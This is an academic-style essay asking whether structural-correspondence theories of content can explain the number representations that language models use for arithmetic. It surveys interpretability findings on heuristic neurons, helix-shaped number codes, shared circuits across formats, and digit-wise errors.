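# Structural similarity and the content of number states in networks that do arithmetic by many partial heuristics

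## Structural correspondence as a source of content

Structural theories of content, from the philosophy of mind, try to explain how a physical state inside a system, such as a pattern of activity in a brain, can be about something else. They hold that a state stands for a thing partly because the relations among many such states mirror the relations among the things. Philosophers developed these theories with maps and animal brains in mind, and some have begun to apply them to large language models, the neural networks that learn to continue text. Arithmetic is a hard case because a language model that answers 88 + 79 without writing out any working often seems to use many partial rules, each right for some sums, and it is unclear what, if anything, the states behind such an answer represent.

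### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of two points 6.5 cm apart on a map, which represent that Cardiff is 65 km east of Swansea. The points and the gap between them are the vehicle, the physical state that carries a content. The content is what the vehicle represents, so the map is correct only if Cardiff is in fact 65 km east of Swansea. In a neural network, the vehicle is a pattern of activation.

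Maps get their content from the people who draw and read them. Shea points out that this cannot explain the content of thoughts. If words get their meaning from what people think, explaining the meaning of thoughts in the same way leads to a regress, so there must be some content that no reader supplied. People read the "167" that a language model puts on the screen as a number, which could explain the content of that output. The content of the activation pattern halfway through the network is harder to explain because nobody reads the pattern.

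A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. A map of Wales with the dot for Cardiff in the wrong place is still a map of Wales, but an inaccurate one. Simple causal theories have trouble with this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by a bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents fly-or-bee, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at the bee. The usual solution is to say that the state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that a history of selection fixes this function, through evolution for the frog and training for the network.

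The same problem arises in arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 157 to 88 + 79, instead of 167. An interpreter could always reply that the model made no mistake because it was computing a different operation that matches addition elsewhere but gives 157 here. Under a theory that has to allow this reply, no answer would count as wrong.

### Relations among states, relations among things

The frog belongs to a family of theories that tie content to causes or correlations. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, describes their appeal: researchers call a structure in the frog's visual cortex a motion detector because its activity varies with motion in the frog's field of vision, and it is hard to see what else could make it one. Such a theory can take states one at a time. A structural theory cannot. It looks for a way to assign each vehicle in a whole set to a thing, so that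 a certain relation holds between two vehicles exactly when a matching relation holds between the two things. That assignment is a structural correspondence. (Where it also preserves an operation such as addition exactly, it is a homomorphism.)

A structural correspondence can match two different relations. On a map, distance stands for distance. Shea's main example is less direct and concerns place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that supports navigation. Each of these cells fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots also tend to activate one another, even while the rat rests, so that sequences of firing follow routes the rat has taken or is about to take. Co-activation thus corresponds to closeness in space, although the cells are not arranged in the brain like the spots in the arena. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan,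 perhaps by picking the route with the shortest sequence.

The view is attractive because a system can use the structural match. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, argues that shared structure matters because it lets people reason directly about a representation and draw conclusions about the thing it represents. For example, a traveller with a map and a ruler can find the shorter of two roads without walking either.

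Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses a summary by the philosophers Lee and Calder to set out the common form of the view. A system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles the relevant things in structure, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. Williams counts Swoyer, Cummins, O'Brien and Opie, and Shea among those who hold some version of this view. On some versions, structural correspondence is the only source of content, while Shea treats it as one source alongside correlation.

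A structural correspondence is too easy to come by to establish representation on its own. Shea illustrates this with macaques in a dominance hierarchy. If we randomly pair four macaques with any four objects, such as coins, then the coins stand in a relation that mirrors dominance perfectly: one coin is related to another when the first coin's macaque outranks the second's. Nobody would conclude that the coins represent the macaques. Most theorists therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence by using it in a way that explains the system's success at a task.

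### Successor, order and addition

The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on have a good deal of structure to mirror. The most basic part is the successor relation. Every number has exactly one next number, no two numbers share a next number, 0 follows no number, and counting up from 0 reaches every number. This relation defines order, since one number is smaller than another if counting up from the first reaches the second. It also defines addition, through two rules that determine every sum. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding the successor of *n* gives the successor of the result of adding *n*. So 5 + 1 is the number after 5 + 0, which is 6, and 5 + 2 is the number after 5 + 1, which is 7.

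A set of states can match part of this structure and miss the rest. The scale of a slide rule, for example, sets out the numbers from 1 upwards in order, but the gaps shrink as the numbers grow. A user can tell from it which of two numbers is larger. But laying the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 gives the length for 6, because engineers designed the spacing for multiplication. The marks therefore preserve order without preserving addition under that way of combining them, so a row of internal states in numerical order would not be enough to show that a system represents sums.

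Numbers suit the structural view better than most things do. Nobody can see or touch the number seven, and it does not cause neurons to fire, so a causal theory of content has little to work with. Ordinary resemblance is no more helpful, as Cummins suggests when he asks what would resemble a number. But if being seven is largely a matter of coming after six and before eight, and of being the sum of three and four, then a physical state can match it in those respects. Swoyer even counts the reduction of the natural numbers to sets as a kind of structural representation, in which mathematicians pick out a series of sets with a first member and a next one for each, and let the sets stand in for the numbers.

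Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of the same book, works the idea out for an adding machine. Numbers are not states of a machine, so the machine cannot literally operate on them, but it can turn button presses into displays. The machine adds if there is a way to read the presses and displays as numbers such that, whichever two numbers are entered, the resulting display stands for their sum. Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge. The upper span runs from a pair of numbers to their sum, the lower span runs from button presses to a display, and the towers are the reading that connects the two. The shapes on the display do not determine what it represents. If somebody crosses the wires so that the wrong digits light up, an investigator can still find out what each display means by looking for the reading under which the machine adds. Cummins concludes that,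 although there is a sense in which the machine adds because it represents numbers, the more important truth is that it represents numbers because it adds.

However, the interpreter must not do too much of the computation. Given enough freedom, an interpreter can read an adding machine as a multiplying machine. When 2 and 2 are entered, the machine displays 4, which the interpreter can read as the product. When 1 and 3 are entered, it displays 4 again, but the interpreter now has to read this as 3, and so is doing the multiplication that the machine is supposed to do. Cummins wants to rule out such readings, but admits to having no general definition of which readings are direct enough to count. This gap matters little for a pocket calculator, where the direct reading is obvious, but it could matter much more for a network whose workings are messy enough to give an interpreter much freedom.

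The patterns of numerals in text are another rival candidate for what the states correspond to, and one much closer to numbers than multiplication or macaques. A language model's only access to numbers is through numerals in text. Williams warns, in discussing colours and capital cities, that a match between a model's states and the world may be a side effect of a match between those states and the statistics of words. Likewise, in arithmetic, a state that goes with 167 might correspond to how the string "167" appears in text and have nothing to do with the number after 166. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish such cases, in which researchers strengthen or weaken one correspondence at a time and see which affects the model's success more.

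### The parts of a language model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number such as 88 may be one token or two, one for each digit, depending on the model. As Millière and Buckner explain, the model's basic job is to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "88 + 79 =", a model with 167 as a single token should give that token most of the probability.

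Each token starts out as a vector, a list of values, which successive layers revise. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information between positions in the text, so the position after the equals sign can take in both 88 and 79. Other parts consist of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, which is called its activation. The word also covers the values of a whole layer together, which Williams describes as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Distances and directions in that space are the obvious candidates for relations that might mirror relations among numbers. A neuron with an activation of 0.7 does not represent 0.7 merely because an engineer would describe its state with that number, just as a column of mercury does not represent 5 cm merely because it is 5 cm high.

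In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, the parts of each layer add their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Because contributions add up, a neuron can contribute to the right answer without determining it. For example, a neuron that slightly raises the logits of thirty different answers contributes to the right one if it is among the thirty.

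Researchers often study what information a network's states carry by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads some feature off the activations. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that the network may not use it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers switch off part of the network, or fix it at its average value, and see which abilities suffer. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, they might save an activation while the network processes "12 + 31 =" and paste it into the same place while the network processes "88 + 79 =". If the answer shifts towards 43, then later layers rely on something at that place that differs between the two sums.

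### When the match is broken

The standard statements of the structural view require an exact match. Cummins's condition on adding machines covers every pair of inputs, and Shea's definition requires that a relation hold between vehicles if and only if its counterpart holds between things. Both philosophers accept that real systems match less exactly. Shea calls the exact definition an idealization, and allows a correspondence to explain a rat's success when the actual distances between places only roughly fit it. Cummins goes further and makes this kind of representation a matter of degree. Galileo's geometrical treatment of motion was not quite right, and one may say either that it misrepresented motion or that it failed to represent it. For Cummins, the two descriptions differ only in how bad they take the failure to be.

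Galileo had a single scheme that was slightly inaccurate, whereas a network that adds by partial heuristics has many that together produce the answers, with no single procedure covering all cases. One neuron may favour any answer between 150 and 180, another any answer that ends in 7, and each may be inactive for most sums. Millière and Buckner report something similar from a board game. A small transformer learned only from the move records of Othello games, and researchers could decode the board position from its activations. When they altered the activations for one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board, which looks very much like the model using a correspondence between its activations and the board. Later work found no single consistent algorithm behind this, only a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. So a network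 can rely on many local rules and still have a usable correspondence, at least in a closed game. It is a further question whether this happens in arithmetic, and what content remains where the correspondence fails.

Four verdicts are possible on a state that helps such a network answer 88 + 79, and the right one may differ between states in the same network.

- Imprecise: the state has one definite but coarse content, such as "a result between 150 and 180", which is true of 167 and false of 190.
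- Indeterminate: several candidate contents, say a sum and the result of some other operation that agrees with addition wherever the network succeeds, meet the conditions equally well, and nothing selects one.
- Vague: there are borderline cases, with no sharp boundary, of what the content applies to or of whether the state has a content at all.
- Absent: the state helps to cause the answer and represents no number.

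## How language models answer sums with many partial heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the language models they examined answer sums directly by combining many simple rules, each of which favours some answers over others. The models neither follow a general procedure, like the column method that children learn, nor recall sums from training. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", the phrase that other researchers used for the Othello network.

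The experiments used Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four openly available models with no special training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare sums such as "226 - 68 =", usually with both operands between 0 and 300. Llama3 has a single token for every whole number up to about 1,000, so it reads this sum as four tokens and produces 158 in one step. Most of the published detail is about Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers.

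### How 226 and 68 reach the last position

To find which parts of the network matter, Nikankin and colleagues patched activations from other sums, such as "21 + 17 =", into "226 - 68 =", one component at a time. They counted a component as important if the patch made the original answer, 158, less probable and the other sum's answer, 38, more probable.

Very few attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, had much effect. Three mattered for all four operations. Each copies information to the position of the equals sign, one from the first operand, one from the operator, and one from the second operand. When the researchers blocked any earlier flow of information into the positions that these heads read, performance did not suffer. So 226 and 68 seem to reach the equals sign separately, without any earlier part of the network combining them.

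By then the network has added some information to each number. For example, one neuron in the first layer responds to number tokens above 100, another to those that end in 8, and a third to those near 17 or 170. The third neuron is easier to understand as responding to numerals than to quantities, because 17 and 170 are far apart in value but start with the same two digits.

The model combines the heuristics at the last position, in the neurons of the later layers. Probes could recover the answer with high accuracy from activations at that position in layer 16 and later, but not from other positions or earlier layers.

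The important components together form a circuit, a subset of the network that is supposed to do the job by itself. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and looked at how well the right answer held up. They divided the logit of the right answer by the largest logit of any token, which gives 1 when the right answer wins. If NL stands for this ratio, the faithfulness of the circuit is

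F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component is at its average. F was 0.96 on average, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication and a high of 0.98 for subtraction. The researchers take this to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. But the score is more forgiving than a count of right answers. If 157 narrowly beats 158, the ratio stays close to 1 even though the answer is wrong.

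### A neuron for results between 150 and 180

A neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Researchers can therefore examine which sums activate the neuron and which tokens its output vector favours. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each important neuron across pairs of operands. They also converted each neuron's output vector directly into logits, a technique known as the logit lens.

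One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The researchers call this a direct heuristic. Other neurons respond to a single operand, for instance when the first operand is even, and their output vectors often do not favour any sensible set of answers. These are indirect heuristics, which seem to supply information to later layers.

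A made-up example with three neurons shows how such contributions can together single out 158. Suppose one neuron adds one point to every answer from 150 to 180, a second adds one to every answer from 130 to 160, and a third adds one to every answer that ends in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. Removing the third neuron leaves all eleven numbers from 150 to 160 tied, and removing the second instead leaves 158, 168 and 178 tied. The real network has far more neurons, with unequal contributions, so it can often lose one group and still give the right answer.

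About 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, so Nikankin and colleagues analysed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits.

### Sorting the neurons into types

The researchers looked through the activation plots and drew up a list of types by hand.

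| Type | What activates the neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result falls within an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 13 |
| Pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | In subtraction, favours 0 |
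| Multi-result (division only) | The result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | Result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An algorithm then compared each important neuron with each rule on the list. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 of the possible sums. The algorithm takes the 1,000 sums on which the neuron is most active or, for a direct heuristic, the 1,000 on which the neuron most raises the score of the right answer. If the rule covers at least 600 of those sums, the algorithm labels the neuron with that rule. With this threshold of 0.6, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation received at least one label.

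These labels describe the neurons only loosely. A neuron can count as a detector of results between 150 and 180 even if 40% of its top sums have results outside that range. The output vector of one such neuron, from the multiplication circuit, gives most support to 170, 162, 171, 169, 17, 156, 160, 16, 785 and 168. Three of these (17, 16 and 785) are outside the range, and the first two look like 170 and 160 without the final zero. The list of rules is also long. The modulo type alone covers 83 remainders, for either operand or for the result, so a neuron with any regular pattern has a good chance of matching at least one rule.

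Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they set the threshold by estimating by hand how many labels were false. The remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, fitted none of the types, and the ones they inspected had no pattern they could clearly identify.

### Removing the heuristics

Two ablation experiments tested whether even a loose label captures what a neuron does for the model. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron with a particular label, such as all those for an even first operand, and gave the model 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the sums that fit, and by less on the others. The researchers say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on sums that their rule covers, and because several types of heuristic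 support every sum.

In the other experiment, the researchers took each sum that the model had answered correctly, worked out which rules fit its operands and result, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the sum. Someone who knows only the labels can therefore predict, at least roughly, which sums depend on which neurons.

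Part of this effect follows from how the heuristics are labelled. A direct heuristic gets its label from the sums on which it raises the right answer, so switching it off is bound to lower the right answer's logit on many of those sums. The experiment also shows that the loss is often large enough to change the model's answer, and that the rest of the network does not make up for it. It does not show that the labels are the best description of the neurons, because ranges and remainders might also appear if the neurons responded to a more orderly code for numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic (Fourier) features, which other researchers found in models doing addition, are part of the mechanism.

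### When the model gets a sum wrong

Within the tested range, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Someone who used the column method without mistakes would get every addition right. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the model fails because too few heuristics apply to some sums, or because enough apply but support the right answer too weakly.

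The researchers compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons were associated with the wrong ones, which is evidence against the idea that errors come from a shortage of heuristics. The total support for the right answer was slightly lower for the sums that the model got wrong, so the researchers attribute the errors to weak support. This evidence is limited because the difference and the sample were both small. The explanation also nearly restates the problem, because a model gives a wrong answer exactly when some other token has a higher logit than the right one.

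A model can answer a sum incorrectly even when its neurons respond correctly. Suppose that the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is active during "226 - 68 =" and the model answers 148. The correct answer is 158, so the neuron's response fits its label. If the neuron represents anything, its content might be accurate even though the content of the output is not.

The other models had the same general structure, with a few attention heads that carried the operands to the last position and a small share of neurons in the late layers that produced the answer. Their accuracy varied, with Pythia getting only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J 23% and 9%. Both did better at division, partly because half of the division problems had the answer 0 once the remainder was dropped.

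Pythia's developers published copies of it from many stages of training, which let Nikankin and colleagues check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the first at which the model was reasonably good at sums, to the final model at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

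On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to exist. That seems right for Pythia, but Pythia fails at 96% of subtractions, so it is a poor model in which to look for a general procedure. The result is also weak evidence about the training history of a model such as Llama3-70B, which gets 99% of subtractions right.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

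*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial system that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, also splits sums into partial results. Single neurons often have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore trained a replacement for the model's neurons, consisting of 30 million "features" that are each rarely active and often have a recognizable meaning. They traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt, then suppressed groups of features in the original model to check that the effects were real.

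Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model computing 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path contains the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

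The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. The rest of the method is unlike anything taught in school. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but it had used the same features as before to get the answer in that conversation. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add in some other way. Its explanation of how it did a sum is therefore poor evidence about what its states represent.

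Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no plus sign. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps the model predict that year. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45.

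In a line of code that computes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9". They also seem to contribute to the later steps that lead to 27. A state that can serve as an intermediate result is a better candidate for representing a number than one that only makes a numeral more likely to appear.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics in Llama3-8B, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku rough and exact information follow separate routes, and features feed into one another along each route before the two meet. Some of this contrast may come from the methods, since Nikankin and colleagues sorted individual neurons, while Lindsey and colleagues traced connections between features. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases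 are successes, and that the replacement features reproduce the original model imperfectly.

### The same neurons for symbols, word problems and code

If a neuron helped with "226 - 68 =" but not with the same subtraction in a word problem, it would look more like a response to a certain kind of prompt than a representation of a number. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this by giving three Llama models, with about 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models' accuracy depended on the format. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

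For each of the three formats, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer from each format, and shrank when they took more. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons depend more on the format.

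For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and averaging out the other late neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the faithfulness. Faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. Switching off the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while switching off an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so these tests cover only the last stage of the calculation and do not show that the model extracts operands from a story in the same way as from a bare sum.

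In the transfer experiment, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right when written as code or as a word problem but wrong when written in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

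The researchers conclude that most failures arise because the same circuit is in a different state, not because the model uses a different circuit for each format. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the copied activations come from a run that has already found the answer. Activations that push towards 158 can be expected to produce 158 in any run they are copied into, whatever went wrong in that run. The result does support the claim that the push works in much the same way whether the calculation is presented as a story, code or symbols.

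It is less clear whether each neuron keeps the same role across formats. Naganna and colleagues grouped the earlier study's labels into families, such as "result range" and "operand pattern", and applied them separately in each format. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons on average had exactly the same families in all three formats. The share was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. In the smallest model, it was 7.9% for subtraction and 6.0% for division.

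A neuron can belong to several families, so gaining or losing a single family breaks an exact match. A more lenient measure, the share of families that two formats have in common, averaged 0.75 in Llama-3-8B, and both measures were far above chance. But the researchers' summary that shared neurons "consistently belong to the same heuristic families" overstates the consistency, since in most cases the set of labels changes with the format. The method could classify only 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition, and the rest had no label.

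This leaves some doubt about whether a given neuron represents "a result between 150 and 180", because rewriting a sum as code does not change its result. The experiment also cannot show whether the neurons represent numbers or numerals. The model has to produce the same numeral token in all three formats, so neurons that only helped to select that token could also carry over between formats.

### Carrying, single digits and written working

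Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into types based on patterns people can recognize, and that a method without this human bias might sort them differently. The neurons they could not classify may also follow rules, but ones no one has thought to look for.

The column method works on one digit at a time, but a model with a single token for 226 never receives its digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that the findings about heuristics concern large models whose training data never forced them to carry systematically. In its own experiments, a small transformer trained on multiplication developed an explicit state for the carry into each digit, provided that the format put a space before each digit of the answer. Training can therefore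 produce a patchwork of heuristics in a transformer, but the design doesn't make this inevitable.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the circuits found so far are faithful to what models do or only incidental to it. The ablations make it hard to dismiss the heuristic neurons as incidental, at least in the models tested. The paper also describes the carry as essential to the algorithm for addition. But a system can get the right tens digit without a carry step, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the rough estimate of 92 already includes the ten that would be carried.

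All these findings also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, most of them small, that had to answer in a single step. A model that writes out its working can write down a carry and read it back, which makes addition a different task. The error rates of Llama3-8B and Pythia therefore do not show the limits of what current systems can do.

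## Evidence for an ordered number code beneath the heuristics

A neuron that favours answers ending in 7 responds to every tenth number, so its activation plotted against the answer looks like a wave that repeats every ten steps. The plot for a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 is one broad hump. Several groups of researchers think that language models store numbers much like this, by adding slow waves to fast ones. If so, the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues sorted into types may be pieces of a single ordered code for numbers. Such a code would support a structural theory of content far better than a list of rules does.

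### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for an ordered number code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 one at a time and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different lengths, picked out waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The period-2 wave disappeared when they added a single number to the analysis, which they admit is a weakness, although later tests suggested that the model does use it. For numbers below 100, the activations also changed almost linearly with the number along one direction.

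The researchers combined the line and the waves in one formula. The activation for a number *a* is approximately

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where C is a matrix, estimated from the data, that places these nine values in the network's activation space. Each pair of cosine and sine puts the number on a circle. The circle with period 10 is like a clock face with ten marks, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a mark. The circle with period 100 goes round once between 0 and 100. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, like a spring, and the researchers use the same word for the version with four circles. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

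Adding numbers on a circle means adding angles. In 88 + 79, 88 is eight tenths of a turn round the circle with period 10, and 79 is nine tenths. Their sum is 1.7 turns, which ends at the mark for numbers ending in 7. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 1.67 turns, which ends at the mark for 67. Since 167 has the same position as 67 on both circles, the line is needed to distinguish them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by running the model on sums such as 12 + 79. They replaced the activation at 12 with the formula's version of 88 and measured how much the logit of 167 rose. They compared this rise with those produced by the real activation for 88 and by a theory-free baseline that used only the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the rise at the best layer for six tasks.

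| Task | Real activation | Helix | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix did worse than the baseline on the last three. The gap on the final one is small but awkward for the theory, because the answer is simply *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number code probably has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

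For addition, though, the evidence is good. When the researchers fitted the same formula to shuffled numbers, the result had no useful effect on the answer, so the formula does not fit just any data. Removing the directions the helix occupies damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for *a* and *b* to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a code for *a* + *b*, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that code into logits. At some layers, the nine-value formula for *a* + *b* was a better substitute for the real activation at the last position than a reconstruction from 27 directions chosen only for how much the activations vary along them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not find where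 it computes the products. The formula for *a* + *b* had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they think this model probably adds in a modified way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number codes almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But when they tried to add by adding positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Neighbouring numbers on a long line are too close together for slightly noisy activations to keep them apart. Storing numbers on circles avoids this problem, because neighbours on the circle with period 10 are 36 degrees apart.

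Codes of this kind are common. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number tokens of eight models from three families and found the same dominant frequencies in all of them. They also trained probes made of sine waves on numbers in ordinary text, including passages about medicine and cooking. In most models and layers, the probes identified more than 90% of the numbers, including numbers absent from their training data. These results do not show that the models use the waves, but they make it unlikely that the waves occur only in GPT-J or only in bare sums.

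### An addition module that also serves months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found stronger evidence in Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the helix account of addition had been weakest. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models place the months on a circle, but the model does not answer by moving six steps round it.

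The researchers looked for a few directions in the residual stream along which swapping the activation between two prompts would change the answer as if one number had been swapped. At the last position, just before the neurons of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% success. Just after those neurons, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the result worked almost perfectly. So the neurons of layer 18 seem to combine the two inputs.

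Feucht and colleagues then copied the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a months question into an arithmetic question, the model gave the months question's sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the model relies on circles that all repeat every hundred, because 14 and 114 are then in the same place. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers when copied into an arithmetic question. Even when the model had answered the months question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, the copied state gave the right sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

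In the question about August, the string "14" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The state that goes with 14 still behaves as a sum of 14 should, and later layers use it to select a month. This is hard to explain if the state corresponds only to the string "14" and its only role is to prepare a numeral for output.

Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The later layers stayed intact in both tests, so these results do not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. The neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds with its own period and changes the position on the circle that has the same period.

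Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's own account of the work, compares this to doing several small sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the result is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and a third that it ends in 4. Together, the groups with periods 20 and 50 can determine the tens digit, just as those with periods 2 and 5 determine the last digit. For example, 57 and 67 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 20.

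Two of the 28 neurons track whether the result is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to its neighbours. The shift towards neighbours makes sense if slow waves give the answer's rough position and fast waves sharpen it, but it would be surprising if each neuron only raised the scores of answers in an unordered list.

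However, Goodfire accepts that the circles are only part of the mechanism, because the researchers had to set positions on them at ten times the normal strength to make the model answer as if the sum were different. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums in which both numbers were large, so the researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

### Errors by digit and errors at the carry

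In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that models adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which comes to 833, are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If a model stored a number only as a quantity, small disturbances would instead produce answers slightly too high or too low. Llama 3 8B was also no better at picking the larger of two numbers when they differed in the hundreds digit (92% right) than when they differed in the units digit (94%).

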